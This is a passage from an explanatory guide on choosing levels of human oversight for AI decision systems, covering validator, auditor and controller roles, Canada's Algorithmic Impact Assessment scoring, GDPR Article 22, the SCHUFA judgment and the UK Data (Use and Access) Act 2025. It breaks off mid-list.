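# Human validators, auditors and controllers of AI systems: choosing the right level of human involvement

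## What validators, auditors and controllers of AI systems do

Human involvement in an AI system, which lawmakers usually call human oversight, is the work people do around the system while an organisation uses it. They may approve its outputs, check them afterwards, watch the system as it runs, stop it, or set limits on what it may do. Welfare offices, banks, hospitals and carmakers must decide how much of this work to do and who will do it. Their answers can differ between decisions, even within the same software.

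The roles of validator, auditor and controller cover most human oversight of AI systems. These names are not standard terms, so it is safest to define each role by what the person does. Suppose a welfare office buys software that reads housing benefit claims, compares them with income records, and proposes to grant or reject each one.

A validator is a person who must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. For example, a caseworker reads the file for every rejection the system proposes, then approves the rejection or changes it. A rejection letter goes out only with her approval.

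An auditor checks an AI system's outputs after they have taken effect and can correct them or change how the system works from then on. Suppose a system issues grants overnight without human review. Once a month, a caseworker draws two hundred of the past month's grants, recalculates them by hand and corrects the wrong ones. When the same mistake keeps turning up, he has the calculation changed.

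A manager watches the daily totals. One morning the number of proposed rejections doubles because a feed of payroll data has broken, and she switches the software off and sends the claims back to staff. She also wrote the rule that the software may not handle claims from people with an appeal pending. She is a controller: a person who supervises a running system, can stop or override it, and sets the limits within which it may act. (The "data controller" of data protection law is something else, namely the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.)

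The office's level of human involvement consists of which of the three roles it fills, for which decisions, and for what share of cases. This office has a validator for all rejections, an auditor for a sample of grants and a controller over everything. Another office with the same software might have a validator for all grants and an auditor for a sample of rejections.

### Four forms of oversight in the Commission's White Paper

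The roles line up closely with a list in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the paper on 19 February 2020 to set out options for a law on AI. Human oversight was among the requirements that it thought such a law could place on high-risk applications, and it described four forms:

- A person reviews and validates the output before it becomes effective. Only a human, for example, may reject an application for social security benefits.
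- The output takes effect at once, and a person can step in afterwards. An AI system may reject an application for a credit card, provided that human review remains possible.
- A person monitors the system in operation and can intervene in real time and deactivate it. A driverless car has a stop button, or a stop procedure, for when a human judges that the car is not safe.
- Designers build in operating constraints. A driverless car must stop in poor visibility, when its sensors may become less reliable, and must keep a certain distance from the vehicle in front.

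The validator does the work in the benefits example, and the auditor does it in the credit card example. The controller covers both driverless-car examples, the stop button and the constraints. These can be grouped under one role, even though a stop button needs somebody watching and a distance rule does not, because in both cases the person acts on what the system as a whole may do instead of going through its outputs one at a time. The manager who stops a system also tends to be the one who tightens its limits before switching it on again.

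The European Commission presented the list as open-ended and wrote that the right type and degree of oversight depends on what a system is for and how it affects people and companies. It did not explain why it treats refused benefits differently from refused credit cards. A plausible reason is that delay does more harm to people refused benefits. They may have nothing to live on until a person reviews the decision, while people refused a new credit card can usually wait.

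### Gates and switches

The White Paper classifies oversight mostly by when it happens, but timing alone doesn't settle every case. Suppose the welfare office changes its procedure so that rejections go out at five o'clock each day, and until then the caseworker can look through them and pull any that seem wrong. She can still review every rejection before it takes effect, but it is unclear whether she is still a validator.

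In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute distinguish a human-in-the-loop from a human-on-the-loop by asking whether the process can produce an effective output without the person's contribution. If it cannot, the person is a human-in-the-loop, and her contribution is constitutive. Other processes produce outputs by default, meaning when nobody outside the process intervenes. If the person can only prevent, modify or override those outputs, she is a human-on-the-loop, and her contribution is corrective.

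An easy way to apply the test is to ask what happens when the person is absent. Under the old procedure, if the caseworker is ill, rejections wait in a queue and no letters go out. Under the new one, every letter goes out at five, mistakes included. The new procedure therefore has no validator, and the caseworker is now a controller with a short time in which to act. The difference is clearest when claims double and staff numbers do not. Decisions are delayed if each one needs approval, but if they take effect unless someone intervenes, some go out unchecked.

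The same break appears in a much older classification. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Their scale has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts by itself and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". This step is one increment like the others on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that it is a change of kind, because the human stops being necessary. They regard their test as an addition to the scale, not a replacement for it, which seems right because the scale still measures how much authority the machine has.

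A person whose endorsement is required before an output can take effect is a gate, even if she gives it with a routine click. If the output would take effect anyway and she looks at it and does nothing, her silence makes no causal difference to it. Baum and Laux still see value in her role, because she would have stopped a defective output, and that readiness is a large part of effective oversight.

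Batch review is harder to classify. Baum and Laux mention decisions that an organisation releases only after a periodic batch review, and they class this as live supervision with a delay, because someone can still intervene before the decisions take effect. But if the batch cannot be released without the reviewer's approval, their own definition seems to make the reviewer a gate. Classifying the role in a particular office requires finding out what happens to a batch that nobody has reviewed.

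### Three timings of correction

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of involvement for people who can only correct a process, based on when they act. Synchronous involvement means watching in real time and being able to intervene immediately. Asynchronous involvement means reviewing the system through daily logs or a weekly audit, then changing its future behaviour, for instance by adjusting parameters or having it retrained. Anticipatory involvement means setting constraints and authorisation boundaries before the system operates. Only synchronous involvement can change a decision under way. The controller's live supervision is synchronous, and the limits the controller sets are anticipatory.

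The auditor fits the asynchronous kind but does more than Baum and Laux's periodic reviewer. That reviewer improves the process and leaves past decisions as they are, whereas the auditor in the welfare office also corrects the wrong grants. An earlier version of the taxonomy accommodated such corrections better. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguished first-degree overseers, who can influence the initial decision, from second-degree overseers, who correct it later through reviews, audits and appeals. One of Laux's examples is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, where human moderators judge some posts and a separate Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the Board acted as an auditor when it restored a Colombian police cartoon long after the company's partly automated system had removed it from Facebook.

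The two papers also differ on limits. In 2023 Laux held that a developer who sets a limit, such as the fraud score above which a bank's system will refuse a card payment, influences every later output. He left it to be decided case by case whether such people count as first-degree overseers. Baum and Laux now count setting limits as corrective, but only under three conditions. The limit has to apply to a system already in service with the support of its provider, the organisation that develops it. It has to suit a particular deployment, and so a particular deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Most important, somebody must be able to revise the limit after seeing how the system behaves; if nobody can, setting it is ordinary design.

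On this view, the White Paper's rule about distance from the vehicle in front would not count as human involvement in the running car if engineers set it permanently. This standard is demanding, but it is useful because it prevents an organisation from describing a threshold an engineer chose years ago as supervision. Limits set in advance are part of the controller's role as long as the controller revisits them.

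Baum and Laux expect this kind of control to matter most for AI agents, which are systems that carry out chains of actions by themselves. Agents can act too fast, too opaquely and in too many places for a person to watch each step, but a limit on what they may do still applies however fast they act.

### One driver in several roles

A person's role depends on the decision, so one person can hold several roles within the same minute. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a self-driving car. The driver is a validator for lane changes, because the car will not change lanes until the driver confirms. For routes, the driver is a controller, because the car chooses its own way around traffic unless the driver overrides it. Emergency braking happens too quickly for anyone to correct it, so the driver has no role at that moment. But if the driver can adjust the brakes' sensitivity or trigger distance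 beforehand, perhaps within a range the law allows, then the driver also controls the braking by setting its limits.

Whether the car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which function is meant. The same is true of the welfare software, which needs a person for rejections but not for grants.

Someone who must act for a process to run is part of that process, which makes it awkward for them to oversee it as well. Taking part keeps them familiar with the work, but Baum and Laux warn that it may take away the critical distance that oversight needs, and that it brings conflicts of interest. For example, a caseworker who has approved forty rejections has little reason to report that the approvals were careless.

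When there is no second person to bring in, Baum and Laux propose two remedies. An organisation can divide oversight into layers, so that someone other than the front-line worker looks at patterns across many decisions, and a third person checks that the office follows the law and its own rules. Or the designers can make the system show where the worker's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They do not claim that either remedy removes the tension.

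### The roles compared

The table separates the controller's two kinds of work because they differ on nearly every row. The costs are rough and relative; actual figures depend on the length of a review and the number of cases.

| | Validator | Auditor | Controller: live supervision | Controller: limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the person acts | Before each output takes effect | After outputs have taken effect | While the system runs | Before the system acts, and again at each revision |
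| What the person can still prevent | Any harm from the output under review | Further harm from a reversible output; repeats of the error | The rest of a run that is going wrong; a single output, if there is time | Whole classes of output |
| Cost per case | High: one review for every case | Low on average: one review for each case in the sample or under appeal | Low: the cost of a watcher, spread over all cases | Close to nothing; the work comes at setting and revision |
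| Information needed | The case file, the output and the grounds for it | Logs, later outcomes, patterns of error over many cases | Live indicators, alarms, a safe way to stop | Knowledge of where the system fails and what failure costs |
| Typical failure | Approving without judging | Finding the error after the damage, or missing it in the sample | Inattention, or too little time to react | A situation that nobody foresaw |
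| Term in Baum and Laux's sense | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop |

Much of the appeal of validators is that they can prevent harm, as the row on prevention shows. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the use of personal data by EU institutions, also considers the period before an output takes effect critical, because an operator can still prevent harm to people's lives or rights (EDPS, 2025). A controller who has time to veto an output also acts in this period.

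Validation can be simple. The State of Oregon's *Human in the Loop Documentation* accepts ordinary office routines as the control in many cases, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket, without requiring a new logging system. For a low-risk internal use, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong: names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy references and any conclusions. The system should supply clear citations and traceable sources so that the reviewer can check these facts.

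A weakness of the role is that approval is easy to give. A person who must approve every case but clicks "approve" without thinking still passes the causal test for a human-in-the-loop. Baum and Laux point out that she provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better than someone who approves each case perfunctorily. The EDPS similarly distinguishes involvement that improves the quality of decisions from a symbolic gesture.

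Sources define "human oversight" differently. Baum and Laux reserve the term for people in a corrective position who are prepared and able to intervene, so validating a system does not in itself make someone an overseer. The Commission's White Paper, by contrast, listed validation first among its forms of oversight. The choice of definition has little practical importance, but it can lead two people to disagree about whether an office "has oversight" even when they agree on every fact about it.

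In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, attributes meaningless reviews to two causes. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The other is output that the reviewer cannot interpret. The ICO wants reviewers to have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge a decision.

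Independence is the hardest of these to secure, because a person can lose it without noticing. For this reason, Baum and Laux add a second dimension to their taxonomy, which distinguishes what they call complementary and hybrid intelligence. In complementary intelligence, the person could in principle have reached the same judgement without the system, as when a judge weighs a risk score against the facts of the case and their own legal reasoning. In hybrid intelligence, the person's judgement depends on the system, as when a surgeon uses a display that marks tissue boundaries the naked eye cannot see.

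The distinction is one of degree and does not depend on whether the person is a gate or a switch. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and can override its priorities. After long use, the clinician's own sense of what a patient in danger looks like follows the system's predictions, even when the clinician overrules it. The clinician is formally an independent check but may share the system's blind spots, which an organisation chart would not show.

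An auditor needs different skills from a validator. Laux notes that a doctor who works with a medical AI must know medicine, while the person who audits it may need advanced statistics to detect bias in its recommendations and can perhaps manage without a full medical education. Outside auditors also have an incentive to please the companies that might hire them again. Controllers, who supervise a system as it runs, are prone to boredom. Drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the ironies of automation, Baum and Laux observe that supervising a system and intervening when necessary takes no less mental effort than approving each of its decisions. The controller has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part, and gets less practice at the task they may have to take over.

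### In, on and out of the loop, and in command

Baum and Laux give precise meanings to terms that most people use loosely, so "human-in-the-loop" in a contract or policy may not have the meaning they give it. Anderson and Fort traced the terms through old technical reports in *Human Where?* (2022). The loop was originally a control loop in a military system. The earliest printed "human in the loop" they found is in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, and the idea goes back at least to 1954 work on control systems for aiming missiles. Engineers of the time were interested in the human as a component. They found human adaptability a nuisance because it spoiled their equations, and they wanted the operator's task to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier".

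From early on, the phrase had a second meaning: a human who monitors the machine for safety. Anderson and Fort think the vocabulary has been ambiguous ever since, treating the person sometimes as part of the machine and sometimes as its overseer. By 1993 the phrase could also refer to a person who trains a learning algorithm, or mean only that somebody was involved in some way. "Human on the loop" appears in a 2000 paper about touch-feedback devices for exploring virtual museum objects, and by 2011 it describes people who monitor software that plans drone missions. "Man out of the loop" was already a catchphrase in 1963, according to Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme.

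"Human-in-command" is the newest of the terms. It entered AI policy with the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which a High-Level Expert Group wrote and presented in April 2019. It means the capability to oversee the overall activity of a system, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. Anderson and Fort object that a definition this broad can cover any relation between people and AI. But the term does identify the authority to decide whether, where and for what purpose an organisation uses the system, which the three roles leave open. In the welfare office, that authority lies with the director who bought the software and can get rid of it, and the controller works within the director's decision.

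The same expert group defined human-in-the-loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which is weaker than requiring a person to act. The caseworker who can pull letters before five o'clock is therefore in the loop by the group's definition, even though the letters go out if she does nothing. By Baum and Laux's definition, she is on the loop.

Recent writing does not agree on what the terms mean. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) ties them to risk, with human-in-the-loop for high- and medium-risk uses and human-on-the-loop for low-risk ones. This conflates how dangerous a system is with what a person does about it, as the paper's examples from clinical trials show. A researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks is "in command", while one who reviews the system's choice of trial participants is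 "in the loop", but both are validators if the output has to wait for them. In the low-risk example, software handles reports of non-serious side effects and passes the ones it cannot deal with to a person "on the loop", but those reports cannot proceed until that person has resolved them.

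## Describing the decision and scoring its stakes

Mistakes in some of an AI system's decisions do far more harm than mistakes in others, so an organisation starts by listing the decisions. The welfare office's software has to match each claimant to a payroll record and work out an income before it can propose granting or rejecting the claim. A mistake at any of these steps can deprive the claimant of the benefit, although only the final step is reported in a letter.

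The early steps in a decision are easy to overlook. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a decision as partly automated when software makes one decision in a series leading to the final one, or when it only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. Sorting applications by complexity counts if the machine defined the criteria, but checking a form for empty fields or applying a plain legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, does not. The test is whether the software replaces or assists judgement. This is sensible for most lists, but steps that need no judgement can also go wrong on a large scale, as the welfare office found when its payroll feed broke.

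For each decision, the office should record:

- What an error does, and to whom. Wrong grants and wrong rejections need separate entries because different people bear the cost.
- Whether the office can undo the error, and what happens to the person in the meantime.
- How likely anyone is to notice the error before it does harm. Kandikatla and Radeljić count this, along with severity and probability, when they rate the consequence of a wrong decision.
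- How much time passes between the output and its effect, and whether the office could lengthen it.
- How many such decisions there are, which determines both the cost of review and the number of people a repeated error reaches.

For an office with 4,000 claims a month, the record might look like this:

| Decision | What an error does | Can the office undo it? | Would anyone notice? | Time available | Number a month |
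|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match claimant to payroll record | Somebody else's income counts against the claimant | Yes, once staff trace it | Rarely; the letter gives only the result | Days | 4,000 |
| Grant the claim | The public overpays, and the claimant may owe money already spent | Mostly | Rarely, without a check | Days, although the office chooses to issue grants overnight | 3,000 |
| Reject the claim | The claimant cannot pay the rent | The payment, yes; an eviction, hardly | Often, if the claimant appeals | Days | 1,000 |

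The first row affects how the office should set up the third. A caseworker who validates rejections sees an income figure, which will look normal even if it belongs to a stranger with a similar name. She can catch that error only if the office also shows her the payroll record.

Canadian federal departments gather much the same facts before they fill in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that scores the risk of automating a decision. The Secretariat also asks who the clients are and what barriers they may face. Those barriers matter for the column about undoing errors, because a right of appeal is little help to a claimant who cannot read the letter.

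### What the person is for

Once the office knows what can go wrong, it should write down what it wants a person to do about it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often skip this step, and that nobody can tell whether a human improves a system without knowing what the human is supposed to do. They list nine illustrative purposes, and one person may serve several at once. They do not match them to validators, auditors and controllers, but the match is often clear.

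| Purpose | What the person contributes | Role that can serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches factual errors, adapts a general result to an unusual case, or counters bias | Validator; auditor if the harm is reversible |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | Controller |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | Validator, or an auditor who hears appeals |
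| Dignitary | Shows the affected person respect as a human being | Usually a validator |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | Any of the three, with enough power, information and time |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that somebody has done something about automation | Any of the three |
| Friction | Slows the system down | Validator |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a human in a job | Any of the three |
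| Interface | Links the system to its users | None in particular |

The corrective purpose is the most familiar, and it covers more than factual errors. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate may be right for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A reviewer who only rechecks the calculation would miss the problem, but a doctor who knows the patient can adjust for it.

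Many errors may remain even when a person corrects some of them. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human had reviewed the accusation, 44% were still wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not reliably measure the reviewers' effect. But an agency that had written down "catch false accusations" as the purpose would have had reason to look at the error rate for reviewed cases as well as for automated ones.

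Several of the purposes have nothing to do with accuracy. A person included to add friction serves that purpose by slowing the process, so an office that later buys a faster review screen may undermine it without noticing. Accountability depends on whether the person could have acted differently. Crootof and colleagues describe "liability sponges", people who take the blame for outcomes they had no real power to affect. They also suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins. Few organisations would state that as their purpose for involving a person, which is a good reason to require a written purpose.

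For rejections, the welfare office might write that the caseworker's job is to find claims refused because of wrong income data and to give claimants reasons. The office can then decide from this what to show her and what to count when it later evaluates whether her involvement helps.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The Canadian questionnaire turns facts like these into a number, and the number determines how much human involvement a department must provide. It is mandatory for federal departments under the directive on automated decision-making issued by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in six areas:

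| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of 169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The impact questions cover effects on people's rights, dignity, privacy, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems, including how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. The project questions cover matters such as whether the system serves disadvantaged groups, and the data questions cover personal information and its security classification.

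Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to manage the risks. Four are about consultations, and the other 37 are about data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and ways for clients to challenge a decision.

The points from the risk questions make up the raw impact score. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the raw score stands. At 80% or more, which in whole points means at least 62 out of 77, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. It then divides the result by 169 and reads off the level:

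| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Data carries slightly more weight than impact. As a result, a system with the worst possible answers on both the decision and its impact, but nothing elsewhere, would score 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. In practice, a very harmful decision usually involves personal data and vulnerable people, so the system would score points in other areas too. Still, the level describes the risk of the whole project. An organisation that wants to know only how badly a wrong decision can hurt someone should look at the impact answers separately.

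*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) objects that a scoring model rating the same five kinds of impact gives different variables different ranges of points without explaining the criteria, and that it ignores how likely the harm is. The first objection applies at least in part to the Canadian tool. The Secretariat states that each question's weight reflects the risk it introduces, but its guidance does not show how it arrived at the weights.

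A score also doesn't show the reasoning behind it. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), which examined the published assessment of a system for sorting Canadian visa applications, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long explanation. A department can explain its level to somebody who doubts it if it keeps its own record of each decision, but may struggle if it has only the completed questionnaire.

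### What each level requires

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allowed systems at Levels I and II to make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human had to make the final decision, and the process had to include specific points where people could intervene.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the division between Levels II and III and described people's roles at each level in more detail. At Levels I and II, people take part in quality assurance and can override the system, so in effect they act as auditors and controllers. At Levels III and IV, people review the system's decisions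 or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and a human still makes the final decision, acting as a validator. Current guidance cites different subsection numbers from the draft, so departments should take the exact wording from the directive in force. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat confirmed in May 2026 that human involvement still increases with the level.

Other duties change at other levels. The draft requires review by one outside expert from Level II and by two at Level IV. From Level II upwards, a client who is refused a benefit is entitled to a detailed explanation. The department's most senior official must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system.

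### A score near the line

Suppose a department's benefits system has a raw score of 90 out of 169, or 53%. This puts it at Level III, where a human must make every final decision. The department then improves its paperwork and data checks until its mitigation score reaches 62. The resulting deduction lowers the system's score to 76.5, or 45%. This puts it at Level II, where a human no longer has to make every final decision.

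The decision is the same, so a wrong refusal harms the client as much as before and is just as hard to undo. The same drop in level happens to every raw score from 87 to 99. Scores from 129 to 149 drop from Level IV to Level III. That drop has milder consequences because a human still makes the decision, though approval moves from the Treasury Board to the head of the department.

One argument for the deduction is that it rewards departments for work that reduces risk. A department with representative data and an easy appeal process probably harms fewer people than one without them. A fixed formula is also harder to manipulate than a manager's impression of what counts as "high impact", particularly when the department has to publish the result.

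The formula lets one safeguard offset the removal of another, even when the two do different jobs. A privacy assessment protects clients' data, and removing names from records may do so too, but neither will reveal that a refusal was based on a stranger's income. Better data quality is a closer substitute, since it may prevent the error. If the person was there to correct errors, the department should ask whether the new measures catch the same errors. If the person was there to give reasons or to show respect, most of the mitigation questions are irrelevant.

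Moving the threshold would only produce different borderline cases, so it is more useful to treat the level as a minimum for human involvement. Level II permits decisions without direct human involvement but does not forbid a validator, so a department whose score fell from 53% to 45% can keep human decisions for refusals and automate approvals. Because the questionnaire assigns one level to the whole project, the department can use its record of decisions to see where human involvement is worthwhile.

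Missing information can also move a system to a lower level. The Secretariat tells departments that do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate the risk when applied to the risk questions. If the department did not yet know the answers that account for six of the 90 points, the score would be 84, or 49.7%, which is Level II even without any mitigation.

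Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when many answers are bound to be missing, and again before the system goes into production, when they should know more. This reduces the problem somewhat, but some things remain unknown, such as how the system performs for small groups of clients. A simple precaution is to score the system twice, first with every unknown risk answer at its lowest value, then with each at its highest. If both totals give the same level, the missing answers don't affect the result. If the levels differ, the department knows which questions to investigate before it lets the system decide alone.

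### Risk grids

A questionnaire with 106 questions is too much for many organisations. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework offers a simpler tool, a grid with the probability of harm on one axis and its severity on the other. A small team can place a decision on it in one meeting, and anyone who disagrees can see whether to dispute the probability or the severity.

However, the two axes leave out much of the record. Two harms can be equally severe at first, even though one lasts a week and the other lasts years. A per-case probability can also mislead, because an error rate of one in a thousand means one wrong rejection a month in the welfare office but a thousand in a national system with a million rejections a month.

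Kandikatla and Radeljić use different axes: the system's influence (how much weight its output carries alongside other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision.

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

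They then assign human-in-command to high risk, human-in-the-loop to medium and medium-high risk, and human-on-the-loop to low to medium risk. Their three examples are bank loans (high), predicting which students will struggle (medium-high) and scheduling patients' appointments (low-medium).

Influence is a useful addition, because software that supplies one fact among twenty can do less damage than software whose answer determines the decision. But the grid gives the label "medium" to two different situations. In one, a system makes trivial decisions by itself, and an occasional check is probably enough. In the other, a system plays a small part in a serious decision that people already make, and the main concern is whether they start to rely on it. Medium risk also falls under two of the three kinds of oversight.

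The labels are as loose for loans as they were for clinical trials. Kandikatla and Radeljić first write that credit approval typically needs a human-in-the-loop, but then classify it as human-in-command in their worked example. Human-in-command adds the power to pause the system if it turns out to be biased. That power belongs to a controller, who need not be the loan officer who approves each loan.

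The rating in the scheduling example depends on how finely one divides the decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate the consequence as low because a wrong appointment is unlikely to harm a patient's health directly. That is reasonable for a routine check-up, but the same mistake with an urgent cancer referral could delay treatment by weeks. A hospital that listed the two as separate decisions would place them differently on the grid.

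### A dangerous decision that is too fast to review

Scores and grids of this kind are based on the assumption that higher risk calls for more human involvement. In the official version given by the EDPS (2026), processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms requires more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight, while lighter approaches may be enough for lower risks. The simpler rule "higher risk, more human review" works well enough for welfare rejections but not for a car about to hit a pedestrian.

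By any of these measures, emergency braking is high-risk. The system's influence is total, an error can kill, and nobody can undo it. Kandikatla and Radeljić therefore write that collision avoidance requires human confirmation or strict human authority. But if the driver needs a second and a half to understand the warning and confirm, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about another 42 metres before the brakes engage. Some people would die because of that delay when immediate braking would have saved them.

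The grid's rating of the danger is correct, but its remedy is wrong. High stakes justify a lot of human work on the braking system, but people have to do it before or after the system brakes. Engineers can test the system and set limits on when it brakes, and auditors can study logs of late and false braking and have the limits changed. The EDPS's wording allows for all of this because it refers to oversight in general, whereas the short version doesn't because it assumes there is time to review.

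So the time column in the office's record can rule out a validator, however high the score is. But an organisation should first check where the time pressure comes from. In the car it comes from physics. On a stock exchange it comes largely from competition between traders, and Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require human approval of individual trades specifically to slow high-frequency trading. In Michigan there was no emergency, and a fraud accusation could have waited a week for someone to read the file. The agency's software was fast only because nobody had programmed it to wait.

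Some decisions are too fast for a person to review, and for some of those, no tests or limits make the remaining danger acceptable. Adding a person with a confirm button does not help in those cases. The choice then falls to whoever commands the system, who can decide not to use it for that purpose.

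## The human involvement the law requires

In the EU, the UK and California, an organisation that scores a system as low-risk may still have to involve a person. The duty depends on what a decision does to people, what data goes into it or what the system is for, and an internal assessment cannot lower it. Canada's directive, by contrast, lets a department's own score determine how much human involvement a system needs.

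### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions made without human involvement. The idea goes back at least to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) breaks Article 22 of the GDPR into three conditions. There must be a decision about a person, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

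An organisation can take a decision out of Article 22 by having a person make it. In 2017 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, wrote that this human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". The general rule therefore calls for a validator who actually judges the case. The Working Party also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds an organisation even if nobody complains. The European Commission later tried to change that reading.

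The law makes three exceptions. A machine may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The law then requires at least an auditor for the cases people raise, instead of a validator for every case.

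The first and third exceptions are of little use to a welfare office, because a benefit claim is not a contract and someone who needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent. An office in the EU would therefore need either a validator or a law that authorises automatic decisions. On its wording, Article 22 covers legal effects whether or not they are welcome, so the grants that the office issues overnight need such a law too.

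### The SCHUFA judgment

Many organisations buy a score from another company and leave the final decision to their own staff. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay, and banks use its scores when deciding on loans. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Rijo notes that this brought credit bureaus within Article 22 alongside lenders. Without such a rule, a bank could have an employee sign off on decisions based only on the score, and neither company would count as having taken an automated decision.

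The judgment makes the early steps in a decision legally important. If the welfare office's caseworker rejects every claim where the payroll match shows income above the limit, the match in effect decides those claims. The Court considered a prediction about a person's behaviour, so its reasoning may not extend to matching records. But the office's legal position would be stronger if the caseworker could see the payroll record and was free to disregard it.

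No percentage defines when a decision "draws strongly" on a score, but an organisation can at least count how often its reviewers depart from the score. If they never do so in a thousand cases, it is hard to believe that they make the decisions, unless the organisation can show that the score was right every time.

The Court has since strengthened the position of people who want to contest a decision. In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, it held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An organisation that regards these as a trade secret must submit that claim to the competent authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

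### The UK's change to permission with safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 in its version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now fully automate a significant decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect, as long as it provides safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

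For most decisions, the legal minimum in the UK is an auditor who acts on request. The welfare office could send out rejections with no caseworker involved, as long as claimants could get a person to look again. This auditor sees only the cases claimants bring, so errors they do not notice or cannot face disputing will go uncorrected.

The law still prohibits organisations from fully automating a significant decision based even partly on special category data, which includes information about health and ethnicity, unless one of two conditions holds. The first is that the decision rests entirely on data that the person has explicitly consented to the organisation using. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law, and there is also a substantial public interest. Housing benefit claims often mention a disability, so an office that feeds this information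 into its software may need a validator for claims that it could otherwise automate.

The same section of the Act sets different standards for the police and the intelligence services. A police force can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. In effect, an auditor must review every such decision, whether or not anyone complains. For the intelligence services, the restriction on entirely automated processing does not apply if a human had "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. A controller who had a short time to veto the decision would satisfy that wording, even without looking at it.

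### Meaningful human involvement

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement.

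The ICO offers a fuller test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). The person should:

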